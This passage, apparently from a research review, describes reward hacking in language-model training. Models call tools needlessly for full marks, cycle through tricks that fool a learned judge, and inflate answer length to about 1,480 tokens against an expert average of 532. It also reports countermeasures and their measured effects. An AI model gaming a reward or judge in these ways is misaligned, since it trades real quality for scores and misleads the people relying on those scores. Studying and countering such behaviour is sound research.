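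Comparing a model's response with a good reference can also prevent reward hacking. *STAR* (2026) describes a model that calls a tool for information it already has. A reward that checks only whether the call is correct gives this response full marks, while a comparison with the best response, which is to answer directly, gives it zero.

Experiments give more direct evidence that models exploit learned judges. In RARO, by Cai and colleagues, the model learned to cycle through a few tricks that fooled the judge, which stopped detecting old tricks as it learned to detect new ones. To counter this, they draw half of the judge's examples from a store of past answers. Without that store, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Fanconi and colleagues also saw the learned reward rise without a lasting improvement in accuracy, especially when the judge scored more often.

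The clearest example is the judge in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), which learned from 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length. It gave higher scores to longer answers. When the researchers trained a fine-tuned model with the judge fixed, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the judge usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own.

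Retraining the judge on the model's recent answers kept the average length near 648 tokens. Another language model preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% when the judge was fixed and 79.0% with fine-tuning alone. But removing length from the features worked almost as well, with 83.7% for a fixed judge and 84.6% for a retrained one. The researchers could do this because they could see which feature the model was exploiting, which is much harder when the judge is a large language model.
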